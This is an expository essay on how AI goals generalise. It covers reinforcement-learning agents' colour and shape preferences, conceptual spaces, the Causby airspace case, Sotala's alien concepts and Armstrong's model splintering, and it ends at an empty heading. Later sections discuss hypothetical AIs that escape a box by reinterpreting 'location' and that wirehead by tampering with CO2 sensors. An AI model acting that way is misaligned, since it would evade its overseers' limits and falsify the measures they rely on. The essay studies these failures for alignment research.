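The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red values or only the green ones. A green line looks the same as the yellow line from training in the green values, but it doesn't show up in the red values, where the yellow gem does. An agent that seems to pursue shape may just have learned to detect green, and whether it learns to use the red or the green values is arbitrary.

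This accounts for much of the behaviour, but not all of it. Agents' preferences between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, which is visible only in the red channel of the image. They expected these agents to agree, but when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

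Within each group, the agents' training differed only in the random seed, but some seeds gave very unusual results. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. A developer who tried ten seeds would have had about a 2% chance of including the one that produced this agent.

### Whether "goal" is the right word

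These experiments each used one kind of training and a few test situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Jason Brown and Edward Young varied the training. Their agents move through mazes of 8 × 8 squares. They earn 1 point for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, and lose 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. The goal can be black, red or blue, and its shape can be a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which makes 12 possible objects.

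They trained one agent on each of the 12. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects, giving another 96 agents. (They would have learned little from blue second goals, because red and blue each occupy one colour channel.) The main analysis uses these 108 agents. Brown and Young later brought the total to 298 by adding 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that brings no reward.

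The tests put two objects in each maze. They included one new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which brought the total to 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent met each pair 100 times. An agent "prefers" the object it reaches first more often. In 210 of the pairs, at least one object had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal.

One might object to describing these agents as having goals or preferences. Their training taught them to find a single kind of object and did not determine what they should do with two unfamiliar ones. They might have behaved erratically, or chosen red crosses over blue rings, blue rings over black diamonds, and black diamonds over red crosses. Describing such an agent as pursuing a goal would not help predict what it does.

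Brown and Young tested this with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each of the 24 objects gets a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often the agent should choose one object over the other. For each agent, they worked out the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. Leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of cases, averaged over all the agents, compared with 50% for guessing.

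The agents' choices follow a fairly consistent ranking, even among objects they had never seen before. This justifies the word "goal" as Langosco, Shah and their colleagues use it, to mean a description that predicts behaviour. It is not evidence that the agents represent a goal internally or plan how to achieve it, because a network that steered towards some patches of colour more strongly than others would also produce such a ranking.

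Langosco and colleagues had earlier tested their definition on paths across a 20 × 20 grid. The estimated probability that a path came from an agent with a goal was 0.9999 for a path to the wrong place, and only about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. These results show that the definition separates clear cases, but the researchers had scripted the paths. Brown and Young's test is more informative because its agents had learned their own behaviour.

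The study's main limitation is its narrow range. All of the agents had the same type of network, training algorithm and kind of maze, and each was trained with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results give reason not to put much weight on any single agent's preferences. Averages over many agents are safer, and Brown and Young argue that their many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for the lack of repeated seeds.

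### What earlier training leaves behind

Among agents trained in a single stage, shape generally influenced later choices more than colour did. The cross was the strongest feature and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

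Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, which process images by looking for small local patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that chased yellow gems also had convolutional networks. Objects in Brown and Young's mazes were 16 pixels wide, and the red and blue used there, unlike yellow and red, did not overlap in any colour channel. Which feature an agent learns to pursue probably depends on how the objects are drawn as well as on the type of network.

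Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first goal after learning the second. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. It ended up valuing crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal remained much more attractive than it would have been without the first stage.

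An existing preference could also keep an agent from fully learning a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent could already find the cross by looking for red, so it had little reason to learn about the shape. Some agents' scores did not drop when the goal changed, because the new goal had a feature they were already pursuing.

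As a result, the order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature. Agents were often much less attracted to crosses if they trained on them second. When the goals shared no features, reversing the order made no strong difference.

### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from nothing but a description of its training. They call their method *latent policy gradients*. It does not simulate the agent's network, which has 4.8 million parameters. It simulates the training of a much simpler agent with ten adjustable numbers, one for each colour and shape, and works as follows:

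1. Write each object as a list φ of ten entries, with a 1 for each feature that the object has and a 0 for the others. A red cross has a 1 for "red" and a 1 for "cross".
2. Give the simple agent ten latent variables, w. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw, where S is a table of *saliencies* that says how strongly each feature counts.
3. Turn values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a is exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither object.
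4. Simulate the first stage of training by adjusting w in small steps, so as to increase P + τh(P). Here P is the probability of reaching the goal, h(P) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, and τ is a number that sets how much that uncertainty is worth.
5. If there is a second stage, repeat this with the new goal, starting from the values of w that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the error. These amount to 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

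The term with h(P) keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. If there is no distractor, training stops changing w once the goal's value reaches 1/τ. For an agent that starts with all its latent variables at zero, this gives a simple formula for the value of any other object φ′ after training on a goal φ:

v(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

The fraction measures how similarly the network treats the two objects. SSᵀ is the table S multiplied by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped).

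In an invented example, every shape has a saliency of 2, every colour has a saliency of 1, features don't affect one another, and 1/τ = 5. The agent trains on a red cross. SSᵀ squares the saliencies, so the shape counts for 4 and the colour for 1, and the denominator is 5. A blue cross shares only the shape, so its value is 5 × 4/5 = 4. A red ring shares only the colour, so its value is 5 × 1/5 = 1. If the agent meets both, it picks the blue cross in exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(1)), or about 95%, of the runs where it reaches either.

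Being only twice as salient has made the shape four times as valuable, because saliency scales both how fast the agent learns about a feature and how much the learned number contributes to an object's value.

The same numbers also reproduce the effects of earlier training. Suppose the agent now trains on a red ring. It already values red at 1, so training has to add only 4 to bring the ring's value up to 5. The ring shape gains 3.2 of this and red gains 0.8.

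| Contribution to an object's value | After the red cross | After the red cross, then the red ring | After the red ring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Red | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

After training on a red cross and then on a red ring, the agent values the cross as much as it did before the second round of training, and it values red more. It values the ring less than an agent trained only on the red ring would. A red cross is now worth 5.8 and a red ring 5, so the agent prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on. If the second goal had been a blue ring, the two goals would have shared no features, and both shapes would have ended up at 4 regardless of which goal came first.

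Real agents are less decisive than this invented one. The fitted value of 1/τ was about 1.4, which would reduce the 95% to about 70% with the same saliencies.

The model fits the data well for its size. Brown and Young measure its error by the KL divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed frequencies are identical. Its error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a model that treats all outcomes as equally likely. No model that ranks objects by score could have an error below 0.092, even with separate scores for each agent. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance, with an error of 0.185 against 0.378.

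Brown and Young also tested reduced versions of their model. A version given only the last goal did clearly worse, at 0.204, so predicting what an agent will do requires information about its earlier training. A version given both goals but not their order scored 0.153, almost as good as the full model. The order effects are real but account for little of the variation, and Brown and Young suspect that their model does not yet capture them fully.

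### Colours and shapes that were never goals

The fitted table SSᵀ gives each feature a strength, which says how much it drives generalisation. For the features that appeared in goals, the strengths were:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Most shapes rank above the colours, but the diamond ranks below both red and blue, which is consistent with the behaviour of the agent trained on a red diamond.

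The other entries in the table show how training on one feature changes the value of another. Some of them concern the circle, the hollow diamond and green, which were never part of a goal, though some distractors were green. Training on the feature at the left makes the new feature more attractive if the number is positive and less attractive if it is negative.

| Trained on | Circle | Hollow diamond | Green |
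|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | −0.88 | −0.63 | 0.65 |
| Diamond | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Plus sign | 0.23 | −0.52 | 0.48 |
| Ring | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Black | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Blue | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Red | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.70 |

The agents had preferences among the new features, but they did not extend their goals as a person might. Someone who had learned to go to diamonds would probably also go to the outline of a diamond. Training these agents on a solid diamond made them no more attracted to the hollow one, but more attracted to the circle. Training on the ring increased their attraction to the hollow diamond most, perhaps because both shapes have an empty centre.

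For a model trained on a red diamond, the formula gives a red circle about 74% of the goal's value, a red hollow diamond about 59%, and a green diamond only about 39%, even though its shape is exactly right. These figures ignore the model's starting values.

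## What happens to a category when a dimension is added

Green circles were new to Brown and Young's agents, but the agents' networks had always received the colour values that distinguish green from red. A learner that gains a new dimension has less information to work with, because its earlier experience contains no record of the new feature. It is easier to see what can happen to its categories if we picture them as shapes.

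### Concepts as regions

*Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) treats each object as a point in a space. The axes are *quality dimensions*, such as temperature, weight, brightness and pitch. Closer points represent more similar objects, and a concept is a region of the space.

Two dimensions are *integral* if nothing can have a value on one without also having a value on the other, as with hue and brightness. Otherwise they are *separable*, as hue and pitch are. A learner that sorted things by hue alone might later come to perceive brightness or pitch. Because hue and brightness are integral, all its old examples had a brightness that it didn't record, but some of them, such as stones, may have had no pitch.

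Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts are *convex* regions, which means that if two objects fall under a concept, so does anything between them. If two shades are red, every shade between them should be red too. Goodman's "grue" fails this test in the ordinary space of colours. The proposal fits well with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people consider some members of a category more typical than others. Robins, for instance, seem more typical birds than penguins. The most typical point is the category's *prototype*, and it need not be a real object. If people assign each object to the category with the nearest prototype, measured by straight-line distance, the resulting regions are always convex.

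Neural networks also learn convex categories more easily. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik invented many ways of dividing up the space of colours and trained networks on each one. The networks were more accurate on the more convex systems, as *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) explains.

In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde rejects the convexity requirement and argues that prototypes only require *star-shaped* regions, in which everything between a member and the prototype is also a member. When a category gains a dimension, the choice between these requirements hardly matters, because both determine very little about how the category extends along the new dimension.

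### Walls in Flatland

Kaj Sotala (2015), in *The Problem of Alien Concepts*, imagines that the inhabitants of a two-dimensional world, Flatland, have marked off a rectangle as forbidden and then discover height. Sotala sees no clear way to tell whether the rectangle's walls go up forever or, if they stop somewhere, whether there is a roof or a Flatlander can get in from above. An endless column, a box, a pyramid and a flat sheet can all have the same rectangle at ground level. All of them are convex, so convexity excludes only stranger answers, such as a ban that stops at ten metres and starts again at twenty.

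Prototypes may not settle how a category extends to a new dimension. Suppose a learner knows only one feature, x, and has prototypes P at x = 0 and Q at x = 4. An item at x = 1 is closer to P. The learner then starts to measure height as well and finds that P has height 0 and Q has height 2. In coordinates (x, height), P = (0, 0) and Q = (4, 2). The squared distance from an item at (x, h) is x² + h² to P and (x − 4)² + (h − 2)² to Q.

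For an item at (1, 0), the squared distances to P and Q are 1 and 13, so it still belongs to P. For an item at (1, 5), they are 26 and 18, so it belongs to Q, although its x value is the same. The boundary between the categories has changed from x = 2 to the slanted line 2x + h = 5. Old examples can therefore change category. An item at x = 1.8 used to be closer to P, but if its height was 2 all along, it is now closer to Q.

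The answer for the item at (1, 5) also depends on several choices that the old examples did nothing to settle:

| How the learner treats height | Squared distance to P | Squared distance to Q | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 9 | P |
| Counts it, with prototypes at heights 0 and 2 | 26 | 18 | Q |
| Counts it, with both prototypes at height 0 | 26 | 34 | P |
| Counts it, with heights 0 and 2, but in units twice as long | 7.25 | 11.25 | P |

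The first row applies if the prototypes have no particular height. Gärdenfors allows for this, since he thinks the prototypical bird has a general shape but presumably no particular colour or age. The walls then go straight up, as they also do if the two prototypes have the same height. If the prototypes differ in height, the result depends on how much a unit of height counts compared with a unit of x, and a learner that never perceived height has no basis for deciding this. The result also depends on the type of distance used. With city-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, the item is exactly 6 from both prototypes.

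### What people do with a new dimension

According to Gärdenfors, children learn to represent volume and height as separate dimensions at about five. Before that, they confuse the two, so they tend to think there is more juice after someone pours it from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one. Three- and four-year-olds similarly confuse "big" with "bright". Gärdenfors considers learning to separate such dimensions the same kind of change as Newton's distinction between weight and mass, which the senses hardly support.

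Learning about volume rarely upsets a child's values. According to Sotala, this is because few of those values depended on the distinction between height and volume. When one did, as in the choice between two glasses of juice, a simple experiment shows the child which glass to prefer. The child wanted more to drink and was using height as a proxy for the amount of juice.

Adults can be reluctant to use an extra dimension. In *Error-Reduction and Simplicity*, Blair (2004) asked 83 students to sort pictures of invented microorganisms into "normal" and "deviant", and a computer gave the correct answer after every attempt. The pictures varied in two obvious features, head size and tail angle, and one subtle feature, the bumpiness of the tail. The best straight-line rule using only the two obvious features misclassified 14% of the pictures, while a rule using all three made no mistakes.

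Blair then tested the students on new pictures to find out which rule best matched their answers. By the end of training, the three-feature rule fitted best in only 13% of cases among students who had never heard about the bumps, and in 24% among those who knew about them from the start. Among students who learned about the bumps halfway through, the three-feature rule fitted best in 19% of cases, and a rule using only the bumps fitted best in 56%. Using a single feature would have given at most 70% correct answers in training, but this group got 88% right overall, so many of them had presumably memorised the exceptions.

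The bumps were visible from the beginning, so this tested whether people use a dimension they have overlooked, which should be easier than using one they could not perceive. The students also had constant feedback, but they still ended up with many different rules. A developer who wants a machine to extend a category "as people would" may therefore find that people extend it in several ways.

### Concepts that may not carry over

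Learning about volume doesn't change what a thirsty child wants. In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Susan Carey (2011) examines deeper changes and distinguishes concepts from beliefs about the things those concepts refer to. This distinction matters for goals because "stay out of the rectangle" can survive any number of new beliefs about what the rectangle contains, but may not survive a change in what "out" means.

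Carey holds that children sometimes acquire a system of concepts that is more powerful than their old one and *incommensurable* with it, meaning that the old terms can't fully express the new ideas. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody could learn such concepts. As Clatterbuck and Gentry explain in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, he reasoned that learning a concept means confirming a hypothesis about its meaning. On this view, a learner whose old concepts can't define the new one can't formulate that hypothesis, so they can't confirm it and learn the concept.

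Carey's answer is *bootstrapping*. A learner first picks up some new words and the relations between them, then works out what the words mean. For example, a physics student might learn that force equals mass times acceleration while having only a vague idea of mass. This illustrates the first step, though Carey doesn't consider it a full case of bootstrapping. The philosopher Georges Rey objected that bootstrapping by analogy is circular, because a child who can see what two systems have in common must already be able to represent the common structure.

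In *A unified account of abstract structure and conceptual change*, Gopnik doubts that there is any radical discontinuity to explain. She thinks children's minds use probabilistic models from the start, and that the same principles account for both their early concepts and the later changes. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), a reply to her critics, Carey notes that some of them thought discontinuities were much *more* common than she had claimed.

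Clatterbuck and Gentry state the dispute geometrically. They call two systems incommensurate when the natural concepts of one, such as its convex regions, are not natural concepts of the other. They also show how routine machine learning methods can turn a system into one incommensurate with it, without representing the new dimension in advance. This is a reasonable answer to Fodor and Rey about how radical learning is possible, though Clatterbuck and Gentry don't claim that children use these particular methods.

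In one of their examples, objects of type A lie inside a circle and objects of type B lie around it. Suppose the circle is centred at (0, 0) with radius 2. The Bs don't form a convex region, because (3, 0) and (−3, 0) are both Bs and the point halfway between them is an A. The learner can replace the y axis with a new dimension, z = x² + y². In the new space, the straight line z = 4 separates the two types.

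A concept can keep all its old members when the space changes and still extend differently to new objects. Here, no object has changed category, but the points (0, 3) and (0, −3), which used to be 6 units apart, are now the same point because both have x = 0 and z = 9. If the learner discovers that the first object is poisonous, it will treat the second as poisonous too, which it would have had little reason to do in the old space.

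Learners can also lose dimensions. Clatterbuck and Gentry describe a learner that has measured the heights and weights of people and giraffes. The two features rise together, so the learner can save effort by combining them into a single dimension, "bulk". If it then meets something tall but very light, the correlation breaks and the learner lacks a dimension it needs to describe the object, even though it once measured both features.

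### Open texture and the ownership of the sky

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most concepts about the physical world have gaps of this kind. Suppose a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Would it still be a cat? People have no rule for this, because they never needed one. Similarly, they can distinguish gold from other metals and alloys, which is enough until someone finds radioactive gold. Waismann called this *open texture*. It differs from ordinary vagueness, in which people already hesitate over familiar cases, such as whether a man with thinning hair is bald. A concept with open texture may be clear in every case anyone has met. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* discusses how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later applied the idea to law, where judges have to decide even cases that the rule-makers did not foresee.

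Sotala's example of a real Flatland problem comes from law. Land ownership used to be mostly a matter of boundaries on the ground. When people invented aircraft, it became important how far up those boundaries went. Under an ancient doctrine, whoever owned the land also owned everything above it, out to the edge of the universe. This simple rule had caused little trouble before aircraft.

The US Supreme Court case *United States v. Causby* (1946) concerned a chicken farm near an airport in Greensboro, North Carolina. From 1942, military aircraft, including heavy bombers, often came in to land over the farm. The approved glide path crossed it at 83 feet, which was 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the tallest tree. About 150 chickens flew into the walls in fright and died. The Causbys lost sleep, gave up the chicken business and sued the government for taking their property without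 payment.

The Court rejected the ancient doctrine, which it said "has no place in the modern world". If landowners owned the sky, every flight across the country would expose the operator to countless lawsuits. But the Court ruled for the Causbys, by five votes to two. Without control of the air just above the ground, landowners could not put up buildings, plant trees or even build fences. Flights over private land are therefore a taking if they are so low and so frequent that they directly and immediately interfere with the use and enjoyment of the land.

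Sotala's statement that courts and legislation limited ownership to a specific height is only partly right. Federal statutes gave the public a right to fly above the regulator's minimum safe altitudes, which for airlines were 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet at night. But the Court expressly declined to say exactly where the landowner's airspace ended. Other dimensions mattered besides height, because the Court's test concerned interference with the land, which also depends on how often aircraft fly over. The Court sent the case back to the lower court for a fuller description of what the government had taken, including the type of aircraft and whether the arrangement was permanent.

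The outcome could have been different. Justice Black argued in dissent that Congress should make such adjustments, because a constitutional rule would limit later legislation. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Justice Douglas's colleagues expected him to write a narrow opinion, and it remains unclear why he went further.

### Unstated and unsettled preferences

When a machine misjudges a new case, it may have missed something people wanted all along (an *unstated* preference), or people may not yet have decided what they wanted in such a case (an *unsettled* preference).

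The householder with the carbon monoxide detector had an unstated preference. Anyone who learns what the gas does will agree at once that air full of it isn't safe. The child with the juice is in the same position. Both only have to learn how the new dimension affects something they already care about, without revising their values.

People who know everything about Waismann's giant cat could still disagree about whether it is a cat, and no fact about the animal would prove either side wrong. The definition of death became unsettled in the same way once surgeons could stop and restart a heart.

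One test is to explain the new feature to people and ask them separately what they think. If they agree immediately, and still agree after thinking about the consequences, the preference was probably unstated. If they disagree, or if the answer depends on who decides, it was probably unsettled. The test is imperfect because people may form a preference while answering and then believe they had it all along.

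A concept can have both kinds of gap in different parts of the new dimension. An airliner several miles up doesn't affect anyone's use of a farm, and the Court considered it common sense that the farmer could not sue. It was much harder to say what a landowner was entitled to at a few hundred feet, and the Court left that open.

An AI system can discover an unstated preference by asking people, but asking can't reveal an answer they haven't settled on. Suppose developers in 1940 had trained a system on every earlier property dispute. It might have guessed that land ownership extends to the heavens, as the legal doctrine in the books held, or that it stops where the use of the land stops. The second guess would have come closer to the Court's ruling, but only as a forecast of a decision people hadn't yet made. A system that acted on either guess would have made part of that decision for them.

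### Redrawing concepts to serve existing values

Sotala bases his own solution on the idea that concepts are tools for getting reward, which he presents in *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), part of his series *Concept Safety*. He assumes, as a very rough approximation, that one part of the brain issues rewards and another learns how to obtain them. Suppose an action in situation s₁ brings a reward, and some action in each of the situations s₂ to s₅ leads to s₁. A creature would benefit from a common concept for s₂ to s₅, because they are useful in the same way.

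An artificial agent shows something similar. The AI company DeepMind trained a network to play the video game Space Invaders. A map of the network's internal representations placed game positions close together if it predicted similar scores from them, even when they looked quite different on screen.

Kaipainen, Hautamäki and Parthemore (2023), in *Conceptualization for intended action*, independently developed a view related to Sotala's. They compare a concept to a handle that lets an agent grasp many things in the same way, and they suggest that new quality dimensions emerge by trial and error when a finer distinction makes an action more useful. They admit that the theory of conceptual spaces as a whole is not yet testable, so their agreement gives Sotala's view only limited support.

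If concepts are tools, an agent that discovers a new dimension should redraw its concepts to best serve its existing values. Sotala suggests that the forbidden rectangle might contain monsters that eat Flatlanders. A Flatlander who learns about height can then ask where the monsters can reach. If they can't leave the ground, it is safe to pass overhead, and if they can fly, the forbidden region should extend as high as they can go. Sotala explains the law of airspace in much the same way, saying that people considered how each definition of ownership would affect things they valued, such as travel, undisturbed use of their land and control over it. The Court's reasoning was close to this.

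His hardest case is an AI that has learned from examples to stay inside a box. The examples describe the box using classical physics, in which everything has a definite location. The AI then learns quantum mechanics, in which location is not fundamental or well defined. It might conclude that "inside the box" no longer means anything, and leave.

Sotala compares the AI to a physicist on the sixth floor. Physicists who learn quantum mechanics don't usually decide that, since location is ill defined, it is safe to jump out of the window. They care about staying healthy and seeing their friends, and classical physics is still more useful for both. They will also still feel hungry if they don't eat, however they define the location of food. Similarly, Sotala wants the AI to be free to use any concepts to understand the world, but to judge each way of redrawing its old concepts by a reward function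 defined over the *old* model. Redefining "location" would then gain it nothing, because by the old standard it would still have left the box. He says he has not worked this out rigorously. Peter de Blanc has proposed a different approach, which translates the goal into the new model.

### How far the old reward can guide the change

The comparison with the physicist has a weakness. Hunger keeps the physicist sensible because it comes from the body and doesn't depend on any theory, whereas Sotala wants the AI's reward to depend to a sufficient extent on its model of the world. If the reward depended only on the AI's senses, the AI might engage in *wireheading*, which means tampering with the source of its reward signal instead of doing what the reward was for. But a reward that depends on a model is at risk when the model changes. The AI has to keep its classical model up to date solely to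 score itself, and the proposal gives no reason why it would.

If it does, the old reward can deal with any new possibility that has consequences in the old terms. If quantum mechanics gives the AI a way to move its hardware out of the box, the classical model will register hardware outside the box and the reward will fall. But if the AI finds a way to influence the outside world without moving its hardware, a reward that covers only the hardware's position will not fall.

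The kitchen detector example shows the same limit. An AI has reason to take carbon monoxide into account if its old reward includes the survival of the people in the house. If the reward includes only the absence of smoke and smell, the AI has no such reason, however well it understands the gas.

One reader of Sotala's essay argued that the proposal shifts the problem to specifying an initial reward function that is defined in terms of a poor model of the world but will still be right when the AI has become far more intelligent. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem and said he had no good answer, but he offered two rough ideas. Programmers could give the AI a long "childhood", in which they gradually increased its abilities and gave it feedback on what was good or bad. Or they could train it to predict a huge collection of human moral judgements.

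Giving the AI a childhood would require it to develop slowly, and would probably leave it with its programmers' values. A collection of judgements would contain many disagreements, though Sotala thought the disagreements could be useful if the AI were confident only about values that nearly everyone shared. Both ideas rely on training cases, which would not vary a dimension that neither the programmers nor the AI had thought of. They might still work if the AI learned from its training why people wanted a rule. A programmer who says "stay in this area so that we know what you can affect" has given a reason that applies to quantum escapes as well as ordinary ones. But the AI then has to interpret the reason, and the more freedom it has to do so, the harder it is to exclude a harmful interpretation.

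A machine could also choose the simplest extension that fits the old cases. A second reader warned that an extension that is simple for a machine may be alien to people. One standard measure of something's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Many very short programs behave in ways that people find incomprehensible, so a machine that selected for short programs could extend a rule to a new dimension in a way that no human would consider. People's concepts might need only a fixed amount of extra code, but that amount could be enormous.

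Sotala ranks extensions by reward, not simplicity, so the warning doesn't apply to him directly. But different extensions often earn the same reward. If the monsters in the rectangle can't leave the ground, a roof at ten metres protects the Flatlanders exactly as well as a roof at a thousand. In a machine, inductive bias will decide between them. The choice may not matter to the Flatlanders until they want to build something at five hundred metres.

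Learning from reward doesn't guarantee familiar concepts either. The Space Invaders agent groups positions by the score it expects, and it may have no concept of a ship or an invader. Sotala adds that people's concepts come not only from reward but also from curiosity and from the way the brain matures, which may explain the child's distinction between height and volume. A machine with exactly our rewards could therefore still divide up the world differently. Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, explains why this matters even for an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That goal refers to paperclips in the AI's model of the world, and researchers have little idea how to keep a model's representation of paperclips stable as the model changes.

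Even with the right rewards and familiar concepts, the proposal works much better for unstated preferences than for unsettled ones. A householder can use the rule "redraw the concept to serve existing values" to decide what to do about carbon monoxide, because only one value is at stake. The rule isn't enough for a court to decide between a farmer who values control over everything above the farm and a traveller who values cheap flights. Sotala acknowledges that people redefined land ownership differently, depending on their experience. An AI that added up everyone's rewards would have to decide how much weight to give each person's, and the old model doesn't specify those weights. In his work on concept extrapolation, the subject of his AXRP interview, Armstrong tries to specify what an agent should do when an old goal has several reasonable extensions.

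## When several natural extensions of a goal disagree

Armstrong calls this situation *model splintering*. An agent moves from one imperfect model of the world to another, and a goal that was clear in the old model becomes ambiguous or meaningless in the new one. The proposed response is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending the old concept to the new situations. Franklin and colleagues want the concept to keep as much of its original meaning as possible.

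Armstrong studies the step from one imperfect model to the next rather than the distance between an imperfect model and a perfect one. He argues that nobody has a complete moral theory for a machine to approximate, but people do manage to extend partial rules to new cases, and an AI may only need to take a few such steps. An idealised reasoner that weighs every possible theory could also miss the moment when its goal became unclear, because it shifts probability between theories after every observation and would treat the change from classical to quantum physics like any other update.

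### Models, refinements and refactorings

In Armstrong's account, a model M = (F, E, Q) has three parts. F is a set of features. E is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. Q is a probability distribution that gives the probability of some facts when others are known.

A model of gases might have four features: pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. The ideal gas law serves as Q, since it determines any one of these from the other three. E contains only ordinary temperatures and pressures, where the law works about equally well for every gas. The van der Waals equation is more accurate but needs a fifth feature, the volume that a mole of the gas's molecules takes up, which varies between gases.

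The second model is a *refinement* of the first. A refinement M* = (F*, E*, Q*) covers all the old environments and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong makes "covers" precise with a map q from E₀*, a part of E*, to E, and requires that every old environment correspond to at least one new one. For the gases, q discards the molecular volume, so it maps a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure, which are two environments in the new model, to the same environment in the old one.

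Now suppose the agent has a reward function R, defined in the old model. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R* in the new model that satisfies

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E₀*.

It has to give the old values on the old situations. The equation puts no restriction on its values anywhere else.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main example uses Yudkowsky's *rubes*, which are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark, and *bleggs*, which are furred blue eggs that do. A supervisor who looks only at colour trains a machine to sort them, giving it a score of 1 for a rube and −1 for a blegg. The machine also detects texture, shape and glow. Each feature is coded as +1 if it is rube-like and −1 if it is blegg-like, and the machine's reward is a weighted sum of the four.

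A rube has +1 on every feature, so its score is the sum of the weights, and a blegg's score is minus that sum. Any weights that add up to 1 therefore reproduce every training score, even if the weight on colour is negative. But sets of weights that fit the training data equally well can score a furred red egg that doesn't glow differently, because it mixes rube and blegg features.

| Weights on colour, texture, shape, glow | Rube | Blegg | Furred red egg, no glow |
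|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The egg is a rube with the first weights, exactly halfway between a rube and a blegg with the second, and twice as blegg-like as a real blegg with the third.

The third set of weights is Armstrong's own example of a machine that has colour backwards. This error can go unnoticed for a long time. If the light is poor and the machine can see only that an object is red, it can still infer from Q that the object is probably a smooth cube that doesn't glow, and the expected score is 1. The error would matter much more if the machine could make objects as well as sort them. A smooth *blue* cube that doesn't glow scores 3 under these weights, so the machine would stop making rubes.

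### Which disagreements count

Armstrong provisionally defines a refinement as splintering R if two refactorings of R disagree about some environment with non-zero probability. New features don't always cause splintering. If the factory only ever contains rubes and bleggs, all the weightings in the table agree about every object in it. They would still agree if some rubes were reddish purple and some bleggs bluish purple, provided the shades never overlapped.

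But the definition is far too broad. If someone adds one furred rube to a factory with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, counting red objects and counting smooth objects give different totals, so the goal has splintered because of one object in more than a trillion. Even adding an ordinary rube would splinter the goal, because "count the red objects, except for the one that arrived last" fits all the old cases but now gives a different total from "count the red objects". This rule is similar to "grue", and rules of this kind would make every goal splinter whenever anything in the world changed, including the time.

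The repair is to consider only *natural* refactorings. A refactoring R* is natural if

1. it approximately matches R on the old situations,
2. it has a simple definition in terms of R and the new features, and
3. the new features themselves have simple definitions.

A refinement then splinters R if R has no natural refactoring, or has several that differ substantially. Armstrong notes that this definition has many loose terms ("simple" occurs twice, and "approximately" and "substantially" both need a threshold) and suggests speaking of degrees of splintering instead. Single features can splinter too, which can be checked by treating "this feature has this value" as a reward function and seeing whether it has a unique natural refactoring.

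The definition applies to familiar failures such as wireheading. Franklin and colleagues describe an AI rewarded for a low concentration of carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. While the sensors work, "lower the concentration" and "lower the readings" are both natural refactorings. The two diverge once the AI's model includes the possibility of tampering with the sensors, so an AI that looked for splintering would have a warning before it started wireheading. Armstrong also hopes to identify wireheading without any reference to values. In the AXRP interview he gave a 40% chance that some formula could do this, on the basis that the AI seizes control of a small measuring device instead of the much larger thing it measures.

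Excluding unnatural refactorings can also exclude the right answer. One reader imagined that the factory manager keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting machine should leave them alone, but the rule "sort every rube except that one" would be excluded as unnatural. The exception becomes simple only if the machine has a feature such as "on display". A machine with too few features may therefore find a single natural extension, detect no splintering, and sort the displayed objects with the rest.

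### Whose goal has splintered

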